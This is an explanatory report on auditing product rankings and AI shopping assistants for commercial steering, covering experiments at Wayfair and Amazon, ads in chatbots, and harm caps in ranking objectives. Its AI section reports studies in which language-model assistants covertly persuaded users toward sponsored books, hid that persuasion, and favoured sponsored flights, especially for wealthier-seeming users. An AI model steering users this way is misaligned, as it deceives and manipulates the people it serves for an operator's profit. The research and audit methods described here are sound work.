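In the model, a film that costs the company more also earns it a larger margin. Customers tolerate higher prices for films at the top of the menu, so the company may gain most by putting the more expensive film there, while customers would gain more from having the cheaper one there. This conflict arises only when the films' costs fall within a certain range. When price sensitivity differs more between menu positions, that range is wider and customers lose more.

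The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 15 films and found the best order of each set for profit, for consumer surplus and for the two combined. The table shows the average shortfall from the best achievable result.

| What the ranking maximises | Loss of consumer surplus | Loss of profit | Loss of combined welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 8.44% | None | 2.07% |
| Consumer surplus | None | 7.17% | 1.62% |

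For some sets of films, maximising profit cost customers as much as 28.7% of their surplus and reduced combined welfare by up to 12.2%.

The direction of these results was certain in advance, because no ranking can produce more consumer surplus than one chosen to maximise it. The size of the loss is informative but uncertain, because it depends on the imprecisely estimated difference in elasticity and on what customers would pay at prices far above any in the experiment. With elasticities between 0 and −1 and a demand curve of this form, the calculated surplus is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum price or makes a similar assumption.

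The result of an audit also depends on what the recommender is compared with. In the simulations, the profit-maximising order gave customers about as much surplus as common alternatives, such as listing the bestselling or highest-rated films first. An auditor who compared it only with a bestseller list would find no harm, even though another order would have been better for customers. The model also estimates value from what people paid, so it counts a customer who rented a film and hated it as having received full value.

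### Personalised rankings at a furniture retailer

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied an experiment that compared whole algorithms. An online retailer showed some shoppers personalised rankings and showed the others a single bestseller list. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched and bought more. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, identifies the retailer as Wayfair, which sells furniture and home goods.

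Donnelly and colleagues then used a model to work out what the retailer's algorithm was maximising. They concluded that the algorithm gave some weight to profit, but that personalised rankings still increased consumer surplus substantially. Both conclusions depend on the model, whereas the increases in searching and buying were measured in the experiment.

A recommender can make shoppers better off overall while still steering them towards more profitable products. Suppose that, compared with a bestseller list, a personalised ranking that ignored profit would make each shopper better off by 3 units, and that including profit in the score reduces this gain to 2. An experiment that compared only the bestseller list and the finished system would find a gain of 2. To detect the loss of 1, the retailer would need a third group of shoppers who saw personalised rankings without the profit term.

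Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, followed shoppers for much longer. Their experiment at Wayfair, where Zuber works, included 9 million people and ran from January 2020 to December 2021. It again compared personalised rankings with bestseller lists. The main analysis covers 635,267 people who looked at dining chairs. Personalisation raised their odds of buying by 1.4% and the company's revenue by 2.1%.

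Shoppers who bought from personalised rankings paid 0.5% more per item than those who bought from bestseller rankings, but Wayfair's profit per purchase did not differ significantly. Korganbekova and Zuber take this as evidence against steering toward high-margin products. The evidence is weak because bestsellers may themselves be profitable. They mention elsewhere that products from larger sellers are cheaper to ship.

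The experiment is especially useful for an audit because it recorded what happened after the sale. Its main finding is that personalisation reduced returns by 10%, from about 6.1% of purchases to 5.6% by the regression's figures. However, the reduction applies only to shoppers in the personalised group who bought a product that the algorithm had picked for them. Those who bought something else returned products as often as shoppers who saw the bestseller list. Because shoppers chose which products to buy, this comparison is not between random groups. Someone who buys a chair like those they looked at last week may be less likely to return it simply because they have a clearer idea of what they want. Comparing returns among all buyers in each group would be more convincing.

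Repeat purchases are a second measure of satisfaction. People often buy one or two dining chairs and come back for the rest of the set if they like them. Seven days after the first purchase, the groups did not differ. From 30 to 500 days, shoppers with personalised rankings had 2% to 4% higher odds of having bought again, although the differences at 30 and 365 days were statistically borderline.

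These results also suggest that turning off personalisation would be a poor remedy for steering. When Korganbekova and Zuber simulated a ranking that could use only the last seven days of each shopper's browsing history, consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18 per person, and price-sensitive shoppers lost the most.

### Hiding products without the site's help

Outsiders can randomise part of what shoppers see. Farronato and colleagues built a browser extension and randomly assigned participants to three groups. The extension changed nothing for the first group, hid Amazon's own brands from the second, and hid an equal number of randomly chosen products from the third. Comparing the second and third groups let the researchers separate the effect of removing Amazon's brands from the effect of showing fewer products.

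Participants chose products in six categories and put them on a wishlist. To give them a reason to choose carefully, the researchers bought one of the chosen products for about a third of the people who completed the task. When Amazon's brands were missing, people chose alternatives with similar prices, star ratings and delivery times. They did not make more searches or spend more time at other shops, and those who received a product were about as satisfied with it. The clearest difference was that the alternatives had fewer reviews, about 19,000 on average compared with 28,000 for the products chosen in the unchanged group.

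A model based on these choices gives the less reassuring estimate that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus by 5.5%, mostly because some people particularly like them. About a tenth of the loss would come from other sellers raising their prices. The experiment could not measure that response, since sellers had no reason to change prices for a few hundred people with a browser extension.

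### Whether buyers recognise a better algorithm

Letting buyers choose a different ranking is one possible remedy when a ranking serves the operator at their expense. Schleef tested this with 298 people in an online experiment that used lotteries as products. Each lottery had stated chances of paying $10, $5 or nothing. Schleef first estimated each participant's attitude to risk, then showed them lists of ten lotteries. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their estimated value to the participant. The other, called the platform algorithm, also favoured lotteries with lower expected payouts.

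Participants completed ten rounds with each algorithm, in random order. They knew the algorithms differed, but not how. With the platform algorithm, they chose lotteries worth $0.72 less on average, a loss of about 13%. They adapted somewhat, choosing lotteries nearly two places further down the list.

Before the final ten rounds, participants received $1, which they could keep or spend to improve their chance of getting the algorithm they preferred. They spent an average of $0.13 towards getting the better algorithm, after subtracting what some spent towards getting the worse one. Participants were willing to spend only $0.15 more for each extra dollar they stood to gain. Schleef concludes that they underestimated the benefit of the better algorithm.

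The price participants faced makes this conclusion doubtful. Raising their chance of getting their chosen algorithm by one percentage point cost 2 cents but, with an average gain of 72 cents, was worth only about 0.7 cents. Most people who cared only about money should therefore have spent nothing. More worryingly, 88 of the 298 participants paid to increase their chance of getting the platform algorithm, even though they had seen the odds of every lottery and had used both algorithms ten times. A kettle buyer, who cannot see failure rates and buys a kettle every few years, would find it harder to recognise the better algorithm.

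Participants' awareness also distinguishes this study from most field experiments. Schleef points out that shoppers in the Expedia, Wayfair and television experiments did not know anyone had changed their rankings. They may have kept trusting the first result because earlier rankings had been useful. Such experiments measure the effect of position on shoppers' choices while that trust lasts.

### Engagement and what people say they want

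Social media researchers have studied a similar gap between what people click on and what they say they value. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds according to their stated preferences. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. This suggests that people would deliberately place some of the items with the highest predicted engagement low in their feeds.

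Asking people what they want can produce a feed they like better, but this depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their preferences 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time, with no preference in the remaining cases. When they set out their preferences through a structured manual process instead, they preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference.

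For shops, purchases should be a better guide than clicks, because people are more careful when they spend money, but they still buy before they have used the product. A shop could ask a random sample of visitors about their budget and priorities before they search, then check how well its top results match the answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranked the same pool of posts from each participant's own feed in two ways, so that differences in the available content could not explain the results. A shop could similarly rank one pool of kettles by predicted purchases and by the visitor's stated priorities. Stated priorities can mislead too, since people may say they care about reliability and then choose a better-looking kettle. Returns and later satisfaction would help show which ranking served them better.

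### What a sales test counts as success

Most companies already run randomised experiments as A/B tests, but they usually judge the results by sales. *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning Finding Optimal Product Displays on Alibaba* (2022) compares two ways of choosing products by the revenue they generate per visit. Columbia Business School describes seven experiments with AI tools in online retail, including search and chatbots, in which the main result was an increase in sales of up to 16.3%. Such tests can show that a change increased sales, but not whether the additional buyers were glad they bought.

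Suppose a flattering photograph raises kettle B's purchase rate from 8% to 11%. The shop then shows kettle A first to 10,000 randomly chosen visitors and kettle B first to another 10,000. For simplicity, each visitor buys either the first kettle shown or nothing.

| Result | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Sales revenue | 40,000 | 49,500 |
| Margin before refunds | 4,000 | 9,900 |
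| Kettles that fail | 30 | 99 |
| Average cost per buyer, failures included | 41.20 | 49.05 |

The first three results are available within days, and all of them favour B. A test that ends after a week would count as successes the 99 buyers whose kettles later fail. The extra price is visible immediately, but a standard sales report records it as higher revenue.

The experiment assigns visitors to rankings at random, but each ranking leads different people to buy, so the groups of buyers are not random. A ranking that attracts hesitant buyers may produce more returns even if the product is just as good. The shop should therefore report failures and returns per visitor as well as per purchase. In the example, purchases rise by 10% while failures per visitor more than triple, so the extra sales explain only a small part of the increase in failures.

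### Later outcomes and how long they take

A company can add several outcomes to an ordinary A/B test. The times below are typical but vary with the product and the shop's policies.

| Outcome | When it becomes measurable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid compared with the cheapest equivalent offer | At purchase | Requires offers that really are equivalent |
| Cancellations and returns | After the return period, often two to six weeks | Some people keep bad products because returning them is a nuisance |
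| Buyers' own ratings, and whether they would buy the product again | A few weeks after delivery | Many do not reply, and few know what else they could have bought |
| Repeat purchases | One month to more than a year | A buyer may return because the first product broke |
| Breakdowns and warranty claims | Six months to two years | Many buyers never make a claim |
| Recalls and injuries | Often years | Usually too rare for a single experiment |

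The best measure depends on the product. A second purchase of dining chairs probably means the buyer liked the first ones, but a second kettle within a year probably means the opposite.

The experiments at Wayfair and the telecommunications company show why the length of a test matters. A seven-day test at Wayfair would have found no difference in repeat purchases. A short test of the film menu would have found a difference in price sensitivity that later faded. Korganbekova and Zuber mention a similar personalisation experiment at Alibaba that lasted seven hours, which is too short to learn anything about returns.

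Later outcomes, such as returns, may also require more people. A shop would need about 23,000 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in returns from 6.1% to 5.5%. Large differences require much smaller samples, such as the 245 of each kettle in the test-purchase example.

Because waiting two years before every launch would be impractical, a company can launch a new ranking but keep a small, randomly chosen group of customers on the old one. It can then compare returns, repeat purchases and breakdowns between the groups as they occur. The company has to keep each customer in the same group throughout, which is difficult when customers shop on several devices without logging in. At Wayfair, about 24% of shoppers looking at dining chairs neither logged in nor had a cookie that let the site recognise them.

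## Tests of AI shopping assistants

A shopper who asks an AI assistant for a kettle may get a sentence of advice instead of a page of results. Pattern-based tests compare the positions of offers on a page, so they have nothing to compare when the answer names only one kettle, and the shopper can't see a cheaper kettle that the assistant left out. A sentence that mixes facts with promotion also has no obvious place for the "sponsored" label that would sit beside an item in a list. Even when an assistant mentions two kettles, it can steer the shopper towards one by praising how fast it boils and calling the other "fine for occasional use". Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that sales figures would not reveal such steering either.

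### How the main assistants earn money

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in US adults on its Free and Go plans, according to the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the ads to 31 European markets in August. Users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI says it labels ads clearly, they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and the ad most relevant to the conversation appears first. During the test, it did not show ads to users it believed to be under 18 or in conversations near sensitive topics such as health.

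Other companies have made different choices. Most of the table below comes from the official positions collected in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The Gemini app entry comes from Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026), and the Rufus entry comes from Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). Companies may have changed these policies since the dates shown.

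| Assistant | Advertising | As of |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans | May 2026 |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview, chosen by Google's existing ad auctions | May 2026 |
| Google Gemini app | No current plans for ads | January 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads in Copilot's search and answers | May 2026 |
| Amazon Rufus | Ads increasingly common | January 2026 |
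| Claude | No ads and no unsolicited product placements | May 2026 |

These are mostly separate ads placed near an answer. Paying to change the answer itself would be different. The researchers who collected the positions knew of no publicly documented system that openly auctions places inside generated text.

Commissions are harder to trace. Assistants can get information from outside tools, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined tools that return ads with that information. Of these ads, 42.2% included none of the five disclosure elements the researchers looked for. Links often carried an affiliate code, which lets whoever supplied the link earn a commission on a sale. That may be the tool's provider, so an auditor who asks only what the assistant's operator earns could miss the commission.

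### Two experiments with e-book readers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far an assistant can redirect buyers. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

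One group used an ordinary search page where the top two of every ten results were sponsored books. The other groups talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
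| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give about 20%. The rise from 22.4% to 61.2% combines the effects of two changes, the switch from search to conversation and the instruction to persuade. The second row shows that conversation alone added 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, while the instruction added 34.4. An auditor with inside access should therefore ask early for the assistant's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to it.

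Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Only 22.3% of people in the third group noticed any, but those who did were about 80% accurate. Most people failed because they suspected nothing, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that an assistant isn't steering its users.

Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the labels and warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The labels and warning may still have had an effect, since the standard errors for the two groups imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. Even a reduction of 12.5 points would have left almost half of participants choosing sponsored books. The labelled group also came from the second experiment, which began about two weeks after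 the first ended, so participants were not randomly assigned between the labelled and unlabelled groups.

The assistants persuaded people partly by underselling the alternatives. On average, they wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about other books, and they attached caveats to the other books much more often. Caveats and flat descriptions of the alternatives predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics as each conversation developed. Demonstrably false praise was rare. Most of these conversations would have passed a fact-check, so an auditor should also compare the length and tone of an assistant's descriptions of better-paying and worse-paying products.

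The experiments measured how far people's choices moved, but not how much they lost. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, they were on average as good as the rest. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It may also mean that participants who preferred the dollar cared little which well-reviewed novel they had chosen. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 in the search group. By contrast, a shop that promotes kettle B would be pushing a product that fails more often, and buyers would find that out much later.

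### Steering without a direct order

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models behave when an operator only hints at its commercial interest. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, with a system prompt that suggested favouring sponsoring airlines but left the decision open. The model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at about half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%, so an auditor cannot assume that one model's result holds for another.

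The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1% of the time, on average) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%). For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. A test that uses only one imaginary customer could therefore miss most of the steering.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten models with downloadable weights, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. Asking for a table takes little effort, but the test gave the models both flights, and a table cannot show a product that the operator's search never retrieved.

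The replication also showed how easily grading errors can distort such audits. Another language model graded the replies, as is now common. In the first attempt, the grader ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original study implied roughly 65%. The grader also picked up the word "sponsoring" from reasoning that users never see, which made it look as if assistants almost always disclosed sponsorship. Auditors who use automatic grading should check a sample of replies by hand and publish the code.

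An assistant can also steer buyers through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 simulated purchases. The model that made the final choice picked the sponsored product in 16 cases after neutral questions and in 28 after a question designed to favour that product. In all 12 additional cases, the simulated buyer got a worse result. For example, an assistant selling a kettle might ask how fast the water should boil but not how long the kettle should last. Everything it said afterwards could be an honest response to the buyer's answers, so an audit has to cover the whole conversation. Nobody has yet shown how often real assistants do this.

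### TourMart, a paired test of a travel assistant

Liu designed the TourMart test to produce a number that a travel site's compliance staff could report. A small language model, instructed to maximise commission, plays the booking site and writes a message recommending a trip. A second model plays the traveller and reads that message and, separately, a plain one that lists the price, the commission rate and any extras. The traveller and the trip are the same both times.

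The second model does not decide whether to book. It scores how well the trip seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, and how much risk and urgency it perceives. A fixed rule then accepts the trip if

(value − price) + message effect ≥ required gain

where

message effect = λ × budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The main test sets λ, the weight on the message, to 1 and caps the message effect at 5% of the traveller's budget in either direction. The rule also rejects any trip whose price exceeds its value by more than 10% of the budget.

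Suppose a traveller has a budget of 1,000 and requires a gain of 50, and the trip is worth 30 more than it costs. The plain message scores 0 for fit and 0.9 for trust, which adds 13.5. The total is 43.5, so the traveller declines. The commission-driven message raises the fit score to 0.5, which adds another 15 and brings the total to 58.5, so the traveller accepts the same trip.

Liu ran 143 such pairs with each of two models as the traveller.

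| Model playing the traveller | Accepted, commission message | Accepted, plain message | Difference | Changed to yes / to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 81 | 70 | 7.69 points | 12 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 87 | 3.50 points | 5 / 0 |

The exact McNemar test of significance uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If the message made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely. Qwen's decision changed in 13 pairs, 12 of them in the same direction, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. Llama's decision changed in five pairs, all in the same direction, which would occur by chance 6.25% of the time and so misses the usual 5% threshold. Five changed pairs are too few for any split to meet that threshold.

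Liu later extended the Llama test to 270 pairs. The response changed in eight pairs, each time toward acceptance, a difference of 2.96 percentage points (p = 0.008). This supports the first result, but less strongly than an independent replication would, because the additional pairs used messages from the same source.

The test also varied λ and the cap, across 36 combinations. The largest difference was 10.49 points for Qwen and 7.69 for Llama. Picking the largest of 36 results exaggerates the evidence, so Liu randomly swapped the message labels within each scenario 1,000 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These random swaps rarely produced a difference as large as the real one (p < 0.001 for Qwen and 0.008 for Llama).

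Liu suggests that a compliance report could quote the main result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 traveller sessions. That would be misleading, because all 143 pairs were close to the point where the decision could change. If such cases made up a fifth of all sessions, and the decision could not change in the rest, the figure would be about 1.5 per 100. The main analysis also keeps only one run of each case, and keeping all the repeated runs gives 409 pairs and different effect sizes.

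TourMart also changes more than the commercial incentive, so it is not a strict paired counterfactual test. Its two messages differ in length and style, and only the plain one has to state the commission rate. Some of the measured difference may come from ordinary sales language that an assistant would use even if every trip earned the same commission. A better comparison would have the same model write both messages, once with the real commissions and once with equal ones.

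The test does not assess how the assistant chooses a trip, because both messages recommend the same one. An assistant that always picked the hotel with the highest commission and described it modestly would score well. An extra acceptance is also not always a loss for the traveller, who still gains 30 in the example and is worse off only if a better option was available.

The main limitation is that the travellers are language models applying a rule that Liu wrote, and no real booking site took part. By Liu's keyword check, 55.9% of the booking model's messages were refusals or hedges, far above the 20% limit set for a usable test. The result shows that the method can detect an effect of wording in a simulation, but it does not estimate how much Booking.com or Expedia steers its customers.

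### The September 2026 audit of product advice

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 117 real requests for product recommendations from public collections of chatbot conversations. In September 2026, they submitted each request three times to the consumer products ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview. They also sent the requests to the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use to access OpenAI's and Google's models. This produced 1,536 responses.

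| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best, overall or in its category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap between products when the request is repeated | 18% | 29% | 42% |

The first two rows cover responses that recommended a product or brand. As with search results, overlap is the number of products that two responses share, divided by the number of distinct products across both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, two ChatGPT answers to the same question had about as little in common as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview.

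The audit's findings do not demonstrate a commercial motive. The audit did not measure payments, commissions, or whether the recommended products were expensive or of poor quality. The researchers used ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI introduced its ads for logged-in users, so they may not have seen any. A model's use of "my pick" could come from how the company trained it to talk. Reddit appeared in 35% of the AI Overviews that displayed sources, and Google has an agreement for access to Reddit's data, but the audit did not test whether the agreement affected how often Reddit appeared.

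The findings are more useful for designing other audits. If an auditor asks a question once before a new commission deal and once after it, the recommended products will probably differ even if the deal had no effect. Suppose an assistant names kettle B in 30% of its answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, the auditor would need about 360 answers from each period.

Results can also differ between a chatbot's website and its API. When asked identical questions moments apart, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12.0% of the web domains they cited, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. The researchers could not confirm that the website and the API used the same model, so they could not say why the answers differed. API results, such as those of Maier and colleagues, therefore describe how a model responds to a given prompt and may not match what a shopper sees.

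### Whether ads change the answers beside them

Several groups have started to measure ads in ChatGPT directly. In an August 2026 study, Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This finding does not show that poorer users paid more. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that one ad in seven was off topic.

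The closest evidence on OpenAI's promise to keep ads and answers separate comes from Floodlight, an advertising company. It ran 550 product queries and found that ChatGPT almost never recommended the brand that was advertising (Star-Telegram, *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising*). That fits OpenAI's account, but 84% of the queries produced no ads, which leaves only about 88 to compare. It is also unclear from the data what ChatGPT would have recommended if those brands had not advertised.

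A randomised test could answer that question, as it could for a hotel that pays Booking.com extra commission on randomly chosen dates. OpenAI opened its advertising platform to all advertisers in May 2026, so a willing company could run its campaign on randomly chosen days. An auditor would ask the consumer version of ChatGPT the same questions every day and count how often the answer itself, not the ad, names the company's product. The company would have to leave its web pages unchanged during the test, because their content can also affect the answers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites evidence that carefully written page content can make search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'.

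If the product appeared more often on campaign days, by more than chance would explain, that would contradict OpenAI's claim.

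## Putting a consumer-protection limit into the ranking objective

An operator whose ranking costs buyers money could remove profit from the score. A less drastic remedy is to keep profit in the score and limit the harm, either by excluding items above a harm limit, subtracting a penalty for expected harm, or maximising profit subject to a cap on average harm.

Each method needs an estimate of how much harm an item does. In the kettle shop, a person who buys kettle B instead of kettle A loses 7.85 on average, if B is no better in other ways. Visitors buy B on 8% of displays, so its expected harm per display is 0.08 × 7.85, or 0.628. Kettle A is the point of comparison, so its harm is zero.

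### Exclusion, penalty and cap

Exclusion is the simplest method:

maximise expected margin, using only items with a failure rate at or below the limit

A 5% limit on the failure rate removes kettle B and puts A first. Outsiders can check such a rule easily, but it treats a kettle that fails 4.9% of the time like one that never fails. It can also remove new products whose true failure rate is within the limit. A kettle with a true failure rate of 3% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in its first ten sales, which would put its recorded rate above the limit.

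A penalty lowers an item's score in proportion to its harm:

score = expected margin − λ × expected harm

The weight λ is the amount of margin the shop will give up to spare buyers one unit of loss. A scores 0.40 whatever the weight, and B scores 0.72 − 0.628λ. A therefore ranks above B when λ exceeds 0.32 / 0.628, or about 0.51, which means the shop must value one unit of buyer loss at about half a unit of margin. A weight of 1 counts the buyer's money the same as the shop's, and lowers B's score to about 0.09.

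The result depends on what counts as harm. If the shop counts only the expected loss from failures and ignores B's higher price, the harm per display is 0.12 for A and 0.324 for B. A then ranks first only if the weight exceeds about 1.57. If a company says it "penalises harm", an auditor should therefore ask what weight it uses and how it defines harm.

A cap limits the total instead:

maximise average margin per display, subject to average harm per display ≤ H

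Suppose the cap H is 0.314, half of B's harm. The shop can meet it by showing B first to half its visitors and A first to the rest, which earns 0.56 per display.

### How the penalty and the cap are related

Tightening that cap by 0.1 would reduce the average margin by about 0.051. The ratio, 0.51, equals the penalty weight at which the kettles change places. In general, the weight that corresponds to a cap is the extra profit the operator would earn if the cap were one unit looser. Mathematicians call this weight a Lagrange multiplier.

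*MaRCA* (2025) derives the link for a recommender with a limited computing budget. With harm in place of computing cost, the operator maximises

total margin − λ × (total harm − permitted harm)

The permitted harm is a constant, so it does not affect which items are best. The operator can therefore handle each request separately, choosing the item with the highest penalty score, which is margin minus λ times harm. A further condition, which *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) sets out for a different kind of limit, is that λ is zero whenever the limit makes no difference. In the kettle shop, λ is zero for any cap above 0.628, because the shop can show B to everyone and still comply.

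A fixed penalty sets how much profit the system will give up to avoid each unit of harm, so total harm can grow if more profitable but unreliable products arrive. A cap limits total harm, but the profit given up to avoid an additional unit of harm varies as conditions change.

An operator can combine them by adjusting the weight as it goes. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, describe such a method from Spotify. It builds a list one item at a time, and the list has to include a minimum amount of something, such as new material. The weight on that requirement rises when the list falls behind and drops when it is on track:

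new weight = starting weight × exp(−step size × (amount so far − target so far))

A cap on harm would reverse the sign inside the brackets. In a large live test, the method improved the additional objectives by 1.8% with no loss of user satisfaction and did not require retraining the underlying model. But in that method, what each item adds to the list is known immediately. A shop learns about broken kettles months later, so it would have to rely on predicted failures, and errors in those predictions would directly affect the ranking.

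### What limits cost in revenue

The classified-advertising site Avito has tested a cap in live use. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site's search results were reordered to maximise revenue under seven limits. Three protect relevance, and the others cover fraud, low reputation, private sellers and prepaid promotions. On 27,000 past searches, the best possible order raised revenue by 4.1%, but finding it took longer than the 0.05 seconds the live site allows. The company therefore used a faster method that swaps neighbouring items, which raised revenue by 2.6%. In a 14-day test covering about 56 million searches, revenue rose by 2.0% (±0.4 percentage points).

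Avito could therefore earn more without breaching its limits, but those limits came from its existing ranking, so they stop predicted fraud risk from getting worse without reducing it. If the kettle shop set its cap this way while B was already first, the cap would be 0.628 and B would stay first. The limits also apply to predicted scores, and the published results cover revenue, not how many buyers were later defrauded.

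Limits that protect consumers better than the existing system usually reduce revenue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) reports live tests at Pinterest. A system that learned to maximise revenue alone generally reduced user engagement. When engineers added an estimate of value to users, clicks rose and revenue fell. In one class of campaigns, the click rate rose by 15.87% and revenue fell by 1.43%. However, clicks are only a proxy for how much those users benefited.

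The size of the trade-off varies with the catalogue. In offline tests on data from the games store Steam, *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) found that relevance fell almost in proportion to the rise in advertising revenue. On some Amazon data, relevance fell little with the first increases in revenue and more with later ones. *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints* (2026) varied the penalty weight on the cost of incentives paid to users, and both that cost and revenue fell steadily as the weight rose. A shop can vary a penalty on buyer harm in the same way, using past searches, to see how much revenue it would lose under each limit before choosing one.

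Recent profit-aware methods often leave out harm to buyers. *StoBasket* (Heng, 2026) describes Tote AI's method for suggesting upgrades and additional products at checkout. The method maximises the expected increase in the retailer's margin minus the cost of displaying the offers, which can include screen space, staff time and the shopper's attention. The formula has no term for products that disappoint the buyer, though adding one would be easy if the retailer had the data.

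### Profit and trust over time

Older research asks whether sellers limit their own profit-seeking because customers reject bad advice. In *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Adomavicius (2017) assigned random profits to films and ranked them by profit, excluding any that a user would probably rate below a minimum. When simulated users always bought something, a minimum of about 4.5 out of 5 raised average profit by roughly 50% with little loss of accuracy. When users became less likely to buy as relevance fell, 4.5 was the most profitable minimum, and lower ones reduced profit. The simulated seller had a reason to keep recommendations relevant because less relevant films sold less often. Kettle B's failures happen after the sale, so they would not limit profit-seeking in the same way.

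Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, added memory. Their simulation had 610 customers, 9,742 films and 1,000 rounds. In each round, a customer saw ten films and bought one with a probability that depended on trust. Trust rose after a film from the best quarter of those still available to that customer and fell after any other. The provider ranked films by

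w × predicted rating + (1 − w) × profit

| Strategy | w | Total profit compared with ratings only | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1 | – | Rose to 0.80–0.85 |
| Mostly ratings | 0.9 | About 20% higher | Rose to 0.80–0.85 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | About 20% higher | Rose, then declined |
| Profit only | 0 | About 26% lower | Fell quickly and stayed low |

Ranking by profit alone earned more at first, then lost its lead as customers stopped buying. The two mixed strategies ended with about the same total profit but very different levels of trust, so a manager who looked only at profit would have had no reason to choose the one that served customers better.

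When customers relied heavily on experiences shared on social media, the advantage of equal weights over ratings alone shrank to about 9%, while the mostly-ratings strategy kept its 20% advantage. The effect on the profit-only strategy is less clear. Its shortfall was 26% without social media, 8% with slight reliance on it and 17% with heavy reliance, which fits poorly with the claim that social media reinforces the pattern.

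Customers in the simulation can easily discover a poor recommendation, because they know how good a film was as soon as they have watched it and compare it with the best one available. They also ignore prices, and profit is unrelated to quality. In the kettle shop, the more profitable product costs more and breaks more often, and buyers may never learn that A existed.

### Does long-run profit already protect buyers?

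Some researchers and companies see little need for a separate limit, because a business that wants customers to come back must look after them. Bad products also cost sellers money directly. *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024) cites industry estimates that online returns are worth nearly $550 billion a year and cost firms about $50 billion. On this view, an objective that covers a long enough period already includes the right penalty for harming consumers.

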